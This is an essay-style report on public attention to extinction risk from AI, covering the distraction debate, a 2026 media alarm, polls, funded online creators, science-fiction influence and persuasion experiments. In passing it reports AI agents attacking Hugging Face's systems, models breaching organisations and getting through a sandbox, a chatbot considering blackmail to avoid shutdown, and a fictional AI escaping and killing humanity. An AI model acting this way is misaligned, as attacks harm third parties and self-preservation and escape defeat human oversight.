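Many critics think that attention to extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems, and one pointed out that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar position, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

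Some critics add that the distraction suits AI companies. A company sued over a biased hiring tool, for example, might well prefer a debate about the future risks of its products. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the tech industry had talked the press into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish", although he agreed that rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale.

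The disagreement is largely about whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that it generally doesn't. Someone who starts to distrust AI companies over extinction may become more willing to believe that their products discriminate. The title of *Big bang, low bar* suggests a different reply, that a danger needs less evidence to be worth discussing when the possible disaster is very large. That could justify discussing extinction even if doing so took some attention from other harms.

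Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, which the Existential Risk Observatory also uses. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

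Each participant read either nothing or five headlines with opening lines, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read nothing.

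| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Still statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

The headlines made participants think AI was somewhat more capable of causing existential harm, and in the first study the headlines also raised concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

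One result suggests that existential headlines do distract from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them thought that these harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because losing a job seems minor compared with human extinction. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study. The simple average of the two studies' results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible, so the paper's title is a little too confident.

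The design was also a fairly easy test of the hypothesis, because people could rate every harm highly without having to choose between them. Asking them to divide $100 of public money between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination would have been a harder test. Five headlines may also have less effect than a month in which every news programme leads with the same story.

An experiment on individuals is even weaker evidence about institutions. Front-page space and Senate hearings are limited, so extinction can displace discrimination as a topic even if everyone cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's findings and leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented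 harms.

The evidence on institutions is mixed. Coverage of extinction did not crowd out coverage of other harms in the articles that Allaham and his colleagues counted, though nobody knows how many more articles on discrimination editors would have run without it. In Congress, the AI-related measure that moved fastest in November 2026 was about electricity bills, and Hawley used a hearing during the September alarm to demand that companies pay for damage their agents cause. In these cases, talk of extinction did not keep other concerns from getting attention. A proper test would compare newspapers or legislatures that gave extinction different amounts of attention and track what they did about present harms.

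### The alarm of September 2026

Experts who warned about AI in 2014 had no disaster to point to, but by September 2026 they could point to real incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Investigations found that about 700 agents had taken part (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

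The largest wave of coverage seems to have followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His warning drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, though one person can account for several views. CNN, Fox News, MS NOW, the *Wall Street Journal* and *WIRED* interviewed him. By the following Monday, AI was the "consensus top story" on the evening news of the three big American networks, according to Bonilla (2026) in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for a conservative media watchdog.

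Coxon had some advantages over the incidents as a news story. He was an insider who had left before any of his shares vested, and he made his point in a sentence anyone could understand, whereas a report on how agents got through a sandbox takes some technical knowledge to follow. But he spoke out after the incidents, and both he and the reporters cited them. He called the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot. Without that attack, editors might have treated him as one more employee who had left an AI company over safety.

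The most frightening statement spread further than the caveats. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models were not intelligent enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. But he too said that current models were not an extinction threat (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported both remarks). Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure of the race would do later.

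Some commentators thought the story had spread too fast to be spontaneous. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) called it the launch of an organised campaign against technology. In *L’Humanité détruite par l’IA ?* (2026), the French entrepreneur Fabrice Epelboin suspected a campaign to influence regulation and protect American companies from China's open models. Bode also blamed the industry. These critics can't all be right about who was behind it, and speed alone is poor evidence of a campaign, because an alarming post can spread just as fast without one. Advocacy groups did have staff and arguments ready, which probably helped the story spread, but that doesn't show they arranged it.

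A Fox News column, which Formosa Deportiva carried in Spanish as *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, criticised the coverage. It said that reporters had little idea how serious the threat was when the industry itself could not agree, and that the volume of stories had fed a sense of imminent crisis. These are impressions. A daily count of articles from July to October would show how large the surge was, and whether it began with Coxon or with Amodei's essay and Trump's reply a few days later.

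### What the polls can and cannot prove

Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives in March, before any of the coverage, and again in September, after all of it. The result barely changed. But people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives, so the coverage could have raised that fear without changing this result.

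Politico, Quinnipiac and ABC all asked people directly about extinction from AI after the resignation, but there is no suitable earlier poll to compare their results with. The Observatory's awareness series does have an earlier reading, from December 2025, but other AI developments in 2026 also fall between its last two waves, so a change between them could not be attributed to the resignation alone.

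Americans' view of AI in daily life had already worsened by March 2026, so neither the summer's incidents nor Coxon can have caused the decline.

A rise in concern after 8 September would still not prove that news coverage caused it. The incidents might have both alarmed people directly and prompted Coxon to resign, in which case concern and coverage would rise together even if neither affected the other. An election campaign was also under way. The best evidence would come from a poll of a random sample that happened to be running from, say, 5 to 12 September, because people who answered on the 7th would differ from those who answered on the 10th mainly in what they had just heard. Even that poll would measure only the first few days of the effect.

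### The issue-attention cycle

In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs proposed that public attention to many problems rises and falls in a regular pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. The problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem.
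3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or as another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created at the height of the alarm continue to work on it.

Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people did not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem was not exciting enough to hold an audience for long. Extinction from AI meets the first condition, because nobody has suffered from it. It also meets the second, since many people use AI and some own shares in AI companies. The third is more doubtful, because the subject suits television well.

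On this account, September 2026 was the second stage, and Mike Johnson's warning about losing the race to China was an early sign of the third. Coverage should then fall during 2027 as people learn what they would have to give up for a slowdown. The outside evaluators in AI companies and any new reporting rules should remain after coverage falls. Awareness could also stay high while salience drops, because people can remember a danger they have stopped caring about.

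Attention to AI may go through many short cycles instead of one long one. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research showing that news about generative AI spikes around breakthroughs and policy debates, and the alarms of 2014, 2023 and 2026 look similar. A new incident could start another cycle. Downs didn't say how long each stage should last, which makes his theory hard to refute, but heavy coverage through the summer of 2027 without any new incident would count against it.

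AI also competes with other threats for public alarm. A *New York Times* essay, published in Romanian by Antena 3 as *Gândirea apocaliptică*, placed Coxon's warning among other apocalyptic warnings, including those about climate change and Covid. It observed that such warnings come to look like prophecies even when the people giving them are trying to prevent what they describe. Coxon's warning included a date, so if AI has killed nobody by the end of the decade, many people will probably conclude that he was wrong, even though he said only that it could happen.

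### Paying online creators

Advocates can also fund coverage themselves. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a programme to fund online videos and other content about AI safety. The programme had supported 30 projects when The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and it planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. At that rate, it would cost $1.2 million a year, which is small compared with Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI.

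Advocacy groups can reach a much larger audience by paying established creators than they attract alone. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of their content in that time dealt with AI's effects on society.

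View counts show that people clicked on a video, and perhaps watched it, but not that it changed their minds. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Seismic staff and others, tested messages on 1,063 people and concludes that messages about harms closer to people's own lives raise concern more effectively than messages about extinction. Sponsored videos might therefore raise public concern more if they discussed extinction less.

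Among the critics of these programmes, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric for a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about a book on extinction from AI, so a connection is plausible, but very many people have encountered the same ideas without attacking anyone. Sacks and Lehane both spoke for the industry that the videos criticise.

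Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness in AI, said that money on both sides had polarised policymakers at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot test this form of the distraction charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who fears human extinction from AI, had nearly the opposite worry, that many safety advocates were too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

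Paid creators, like editors, are tempted to choose the most alarming version of a story. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then received 10 million views. Spartz has since moved from industry news to stories about how superhuman AI could take over the world, because he thinks stories reach a more primitive emotion.

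## Science fiction and other cultural narratives about dangerous machines

Spartz switched to stories because he thought they would move people more than news does. People told stories about dangerous machines long before any researcher warned about them. In Greek myth, the bronze giant Talos patrolled Crete and threw stones at pirates. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel against their masters and destroy them. *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels made a similar plot famous around the world. "Pop culture has this huge power to shape peoples' thinking," the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*. Many people share her view, but the evidence for it is limited.

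### Four ways a story could matter

A story can make a scenario easy to imagine. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when examples of it come to mind easily. Someone who has watched the computer HAL lock an astronaut out of his ship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can picture a machine disobeying, even if they have never read about AI safety.

A story can also give people the wrong idea of the danger. In the Terminator films, a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity and sends robots to kill the survivors. Eden wrote in 2016 that nearly all serious accounts of the risk reject this scenario and emphasise indifference instead of malevolence. An AI that ran a country's factories, for example, might take land and electricity that people needed to live, much as a builder destroys an anthill without having anything against ants. A viewer who expects Skynet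 might see no robots or sign of malice in a data centre and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

Opponents can use stories about dangerous machines to dismiss concern about AI as fiction. Eden complained that critics often attacked film plots instead of the researchers' arguments, and that some even attributed those plots to authors who had explicitly rejected them. A senator who publicly raises the risk of losing control of AI therefore has to expect jokes about The Terminator.

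Stories may also draw people into building AI or opposing it. Yudkowsky has written that he chose his life's work as a teenager, after reading a passage about intelligence greater than ours by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. He first wanted to create such an intelligence, and later became one of the best-known people warning against it.

These effects can work against each other. The same film might frighten a voter and make her senator less willing to be seen agreeing with her, so determining whether fiction increases or reduces support for the concern requires evidence.

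### Where people get their ideas of AI

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they learned about AI, 45 per cent named social media, 42 per cent television reports and commentary, and 40 per cent films or TV shows. Only 13 per cent said they learned from using products that contained AI. That last figure must be far out of date now that so many people use chatbots, and the share who rely on films may have fallen.

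Some respondents mentioned films unprompted. One American asked whether nobody watched science fiction, saying it always ends badly, and an Australian wrote that AI could be the start of something amazing or the beginning of the end, as in *The Terminator*. But people don't always know where their beliefs come from, and someone who already disliked AI might mention *The Terminator* just because it explains her view quickly.

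Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain in the late 2010s for *Scary Robots*. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI read eight short statements of common hopes and fears about it. They said whether they had come across each one, how it made them feel, and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table shows three of the four fears and the most popular hope.

| Statement | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
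|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier ("ease") | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| AI replaces the need for humans in jobs and relationships ("obsolescence") | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| AI enables computers to become more powerful than us ("uprising") | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| People prefer AI's company to that of humans ("alienation") | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |

Almost twice as many people thought the "uprising" likely as thought it unlikely, but the statement they read did not mention a revolt. Computers could become more powerful than people without anyone objecting, so the 30 per cent are not all predicting a robot war. Between 20 and 23 per cent of each age group thought the scenario would affect them personally in their lifetime.

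People tended to think the better-known statements more likely. Across all eight, the correlation between the share who had heard of a statement and the share who thought it likely is about 0.8. Hearing a story might make it easier to believe, but the correlation could also arise because people mostly repeat stories that already sound plausible. With only eight data points, it is weak evidence in any case.

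Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues rightly considered these mentions too few to draw conclusions from. The question wasn't about sources, so respondents could have taken their whole idea of AI from a film without naming it.

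People in the lower social grades were less likely to have heard of the "uprising" than people in the higher ones (39 per cent compared with 47), even though they are more likely to read British tabloids, which often illustrate stories about AI with the Terminator. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures of killer robots in the press drive awareness.

### What experiments have found

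Surveys have found that people who watch a lot of science fiction differ from others in their attitudes to AI, robots and gene editing. These correlations don't establish that science fiction caused the differences, because people choose what they watch. Comparing viewers with non-viewers is also difficult because there are few non-viewers. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of Americans had seen none of several well-known films about AI.

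The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter avoided part of this problem by varying whether people were thinking about films. As they explained on the politics site Good Authority, they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person deciding. Half first answered questions about which science fiction films they had seen. Some respondents read the term "killer robots" and others read a more neutral one.

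Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference overall, but with about 500 people in each half, Young and Carpenter could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points. People who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and reminding them of the films strengthened their opposition. This is some evidence that fiction affects enthusiasts, but effects that appear only in a small subgroup should be treated with caution. The experiment also could not remove the influence of the decades of films that everyone in both halves had already seen.

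In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing thief and his robot carer, or a comedy about a man who says he can travel in time. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. Students with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern held two weeks later.

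Only the choice of film was random, so the later links in this chain are correlations, and the sample was tiny. The experiment shows that a film can help people make sense of an unfamiliar technology, which supports the idea that stories make scenarios easier to imagine. But the robot was friendly, so the experiment does not show that a frightening film would make people think a catastrophe more likely.

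Viewers may also discount what they see in science fiction. Appel and colleagues describe work by David Rapp and others, who found that people answering questions about the real world used information from a fantastical story, but less often than information from an ordinary one.

Frightening stories might influence which responses to a danger people consider justified. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. It found no sign that such fiction reduced political trust or people's sense that they could make a difference. The study was about dystopian fiction in general, and people who consider an act justified will not necessarily commit it.

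None of these experimenters showed people a film about an AI catastrophe and then asked how likely they thought extinction was. That experiment would be fairly simple, and it would test the usual complaint against *The Terminator* better than all the surveys above.

### Why the robots keep revolting

Between May 2017 and May 2018, more than 150 researchers, journalists, artists and officials met at four workshops to discuss how people portray AI. The resulting report, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, gives practical reasons why films keep featuring hostile robots. Actors have bodies, so an intelligent machine is easiest to show on screen in human form. A plot needs conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong is dull. Studios also prefer films that resemble earlier successes, as the director Lana Wachowski complained.

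The researchers' scenario is hard to film because a system that pursues the wrong goal on a million servers has no face, and if it is much cleverer than people, there may not be much of a fight. Some writers have come close to depicting it. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a vast machine for everything and worship it until it breaks down. Eden thought that *2001* and *Ex Machina* were also subtler than the usual story of a machine uprising.

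The workshop participants worried that false fears would lead to bad regulation and distract from problems such as biased algorithms. Their report records informed opinion and is not presented as a systematic review. It is good evidence of which images are common in Britain, but much weaker evidence of how those images affect the people who see them.

The hostile-robot story can affect educated critics too. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues against Bostrom that there is no reason to think a program built to pursue a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. This would be a good objection to Skynet, but Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence, meaning the program would seek power only as a means to its original goal. Grba's other objection, that Bostrom takes the arrival of superintelligence for granted, doesn't depend on this confusion and is more serious.

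People often dismiss concern about existential risk from AI as science fiction, but it is unclear whether films about dangerous machines have reduced support for it. President Trump used the word "hoax" and gave economic and political reasons for refusing a slowdown. Without *The Terminator*, opponents would presumably have found another way to mock the idea.

### Engineers who read science fiction

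Grba thinks that science fiction has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that this is partly harmful because it can make ideas attractive whether or not they are sound. Many anecdotes support his claim about inspiration. When OpenAI introduced a talking version of ChatGPT in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. AI researchers have also influenced science fiction. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, for example, advised the makers of *2001*.

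Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, and found science fiction mentioned in 83. In 31 of these, the mention was irrelevant, such as a list of film genres. The remaining 52 are less than 1 per cent of the papers searched. More than a third of the 83 dated from 2015 to 2017, so references were becoming more common.

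Researchers can love science fiction without mentioning it in a paper, so this probably underestimates its influence. But a reference doesn't show that a book or film drew anyone into the field. The best evidence for recruitment is what people say about their own lives, though many readers of the same novels chose unrelated careers. Estimating the effect would require comparing AI researchers with similar people in other technical fields, and asking both groups what they read before choosing a career.

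### Two films about nuclear war

Researchers know more about Cold War films. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a Soviet attack destroys Kansas City and leaves people in a nearby town dying of radiation sickness. Supporters of nuclear disarmament hoped the film would win people over, which some conservatives feared.

Several groups of researchers, including the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985), questioned people before and after the broadcast. They generally found that the film made people think more about nuclear war, at least for a time, but changed few opinions about arms policy. In the terms used for AI, it raised salience without producing much new support for a particular remedy.

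President Reagan had seen the film at a private screening in October. He wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, and that America had to do all it could to keep a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. A disarmament campaigner could have been just as depressed and concluded that America should give up its deterrent. A film about an AI catastrophe could also strengthen both Sanders's case for a ban and Mike Johnson's case for beating China.

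The comparison between *The Day After* and a film about AI is limited because viewers in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy a city. A film about AI would have to persuade many viewers that the disaster could happen at all. It might change more minds as a result, or be easier to dismiss.

*WarGames*, released in June 1983, seems to have had its main effect on one viewer, President Reagan. In the film, a teenager connects to a military computer that simulates nuclear war, and the computer nearly starts a real one because it does not distinguish between the game and the world. The plot is unusually close to researchers' idea of an AI that does terrible harm without intending to. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film at Camp David and a few days later asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs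 of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

Kaplan describes the best-documented case of a film about a dangerous machine leading to a government policy. But specialists had worried about computer security since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. The film therefore brought an existing expert warning to the president's attention, and officials were ready to answer when he asked. The directive dealt with intruders, not the danger of letting computers control weapons. No one can say whether the government would have acted a year or two later without the film.

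A similar but weaker story involves AI. Bruce Reed, then a White House deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that President Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain before he signed his executive order on AI. Reed suggested that the film gave Biden more to worry about, but he also said Biden had already been studying the subject for months.

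### The "rapture of the nerds"

Some critics see fear of AI as religion in disguise. The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" mocks people who expect a *singularity*, a point after which superhuman intelligence changes the world beyond recognition. It refers to the rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. Eden reports that several academic critics he invited to contribute to a 2013 book on the singularity viewed it as a religious idea. Grba, who uses the variant "rapture of the geeks", argues that such speculation appeals to fantasies of omnipotence and immortality and to a taste for magical thinking.

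Some versions of the idea do resemble religion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with machines and escape disease and ageing, which is much like salvation. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made this comparison at length in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*.

The comparison with religion fits the fear of extinction less well. Eden distinguishes two predictions called the "singularity". In one, people enhance their own minds and escape most of their present miseries; in the other, machines surpass us and may kill us. Someone who accepts only the second expects nobody to be saved, so she has no reason to feel chosen. But the two groups have always overlapped, since many people in the AI safety community also hope that a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and bring enormous wealth. Critics are right that these people see an unusually dramatic choice between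 heaven and hell.

Fear of AI could exactly resemble older stories about the end of the world and still be correct. People predicted the end of the world for thousands of years before 1945, and those predictions have no bearing on whether a nuclear war could kill billions. The comparison is more useful for judging how much weight to give public belief. If people find such stories attractive for reasons unrelated to their truth, the number who believe one is weaker evidence that it is true.

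Religious ideas can also win support for the concern. A believer might object to superintelligence as an attempt to play God, an association the Royal Society traces to medieval tales of a talking bronze head. The Christian leaders who endorsed the March 2026 declaration on keeping people in charge of AI could do so without accepting Bostrom's reasoning. No good survey seems to have separated religious reasons for fearing AI from secular ones.

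### Is Japan different?

Writers on AI often claim that the West fears robots because of characters like the Terminator, while Japan likes them because of characters like Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a schoolboy. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced a workshop report, made this comparison. The report adds Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, a friendly robot whose comics ran from 1952 to 1968.

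Japanese fiction does seem broadly friendlier to robots than Western fiction, but it is much less clear that Japanese people like AI more as a result. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (2019) cites research in which people in Western countries tended to see robots as harmful and as a threat to what makes humans special, while the Japanese public did not. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or care for people, which is roughly the role the robot Doraemon plays in fiction. The roboticist Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared several countries in 2007 and were surprised to find that Japanese participants were not especially positive about robots.

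Kelley and colleagues' survey shows how much countries can differ, though it did not include Japan. They asked people what feelings or emotions came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence", and grouped the answers.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Expect AI to be mostly bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 14% |
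| United States | 30% | 15% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 8% |

Films cannot easily explain this pattern. Hollywood sells its films nearly everywhere, and France was about as worried as the English-speaking countries. Income may explain it better, since the three poorest countries were the most excited. But the samples in those countries came from internet users, who were younger and more urban than the population, and Kelley and colleagues warn that survey panelists in India are especially prone to giving answers meant to please.

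Of the eight countries, South Korea is the closest to Japan, and its results only partly support the usual claim. Few South Koreans expressed worry, and they were the most likely of any nationality to describe AI as useful. Yet 61 per cent thought that AI would weaken personal relationships, the highest share of any country. People in a country can be relaxed about AI in general but uneasy about it as a companion, so ranking whole cultures by how much they fear robots makes little sense. None of these studies measured whether people in Japan believe in extinction from AI.

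### The Butlerian Jihad

Some activists and ordinary social media users now call for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, often as a joke. The phrase comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), in which humanity long ago destroyed its thinking machines in a revolt of that name and now lives by the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The name probably refers to the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 published a letter proposing war to the death against machines before they could become our masters.

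The phrase "Butlerian Jihad" is useful because it describes a ban that lasted. The people of Herbert's novel got rid of their machines and built an interstellar civilisation without them, whereas in the film *The Matrix* machines have already enslaved humanity. But "jihad" suggests a holy war to most English speakers, so a movement seeking senators' votes for its bills has good reason to avoid the word. The experiments on dystopian fiction suggest another reason for care, since they found that such stories made violence seem easier to justify.

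It is also unclear what people who use the slogan fear. A character in *Dune* explains that people handed their thinking over to machines, which let other people who owned machines enslave them. This complaint about who holds power would suit a critic of the AI companies who dismisses the risk of extinction. Later novels by Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian turned the revolt into a war against robot overlords, which would suit a reader who fears extinction. The evidence on how activists use the slogan is entirely anecdotal, and it would be a mistake to count everyone who repeats it as concerned about existential risk.

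### A bestseller and two documentaries

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, and that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use up what humanity needs to survive. They call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, which is rare for a book on computer science.

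Yudkowsky and Soares's book is non-fiction, but a large part of it is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it, hides, gathers resources and eventually wipes people out, though it doesn't hate anyone. The story is meant to make the researchers' argument as easy to picture as Skynet, but a reader may still remember it as another tale of a machine that kills everyone.

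Sales figures are weak evidence that the book changed readers' minds, because many buyers were probably already worried and some people never finish the books they buy. The book may have had more influence through the interviews and reviews it prompted, which reached people who would never have bought it.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened at the Sundance film festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas in March. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who fear AI and people who welcome it what kind of world his child will live in. He also interviews the heads of leading AI companies. Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, shown at the same festival, is closer to hype scepticism and could give audiences quite different reasons to distrust the same companies. It connects the industry's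 idea of intelligence with the history of eugenics.

Nobody seems to have surveyed audiences before and after either film, as researchers did with *The Day After*. Quinnipiac's March and September polls show no sign of a large effect on general opinion. A large effect would be surprising anyway. In 1983 most American households had only a handful of channels, and nearly half the country could watch the same film on a Sunday night. A documentary in cinemas reaches a tiny fraction of that audience, and its viewers have chosen to pay to see a film about AI.

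## What happens when people hear the arguments

Researchers and campaigners have run small trials in which people read or heard the case for concern about extinction from AI and then gave their views. Usually some people become more concerned, while many don't change their minds. The size of the apparent change depends a good deal on how the trial measures it.

### Asking the same question twice

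In the simplest design, researchers ask people a question, give them something to read or watch, and ask again. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 trial of this kind, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people saw news articles or videos about existential risk from AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did. The trial had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without seeing the material.

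For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would wipe out or "substantially" disempower humanity, read one short argument, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People change their answers even when nobody has persuaded them, so the argument did not necessarily cause all of these changes.

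One of the eleven arguments in the poll was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling. So people who call an argument compelling may mean very little by it, or may be judging whether it is a good argument for something else.

In its first round, AI Impacts also printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about all these trials, because people outside a trial usually hear counterarguments too.

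Asking people directly whether a text has changed their mind produces a much larger effect. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, read one of four short texts. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. But three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and some readers may have chosen one of these out of politeness, since they could easily guess that Wilson hoped for it.

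### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 attendees who filled in a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

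The median makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so the median could not fall between 50 and 70. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of attendees did not change their answer.

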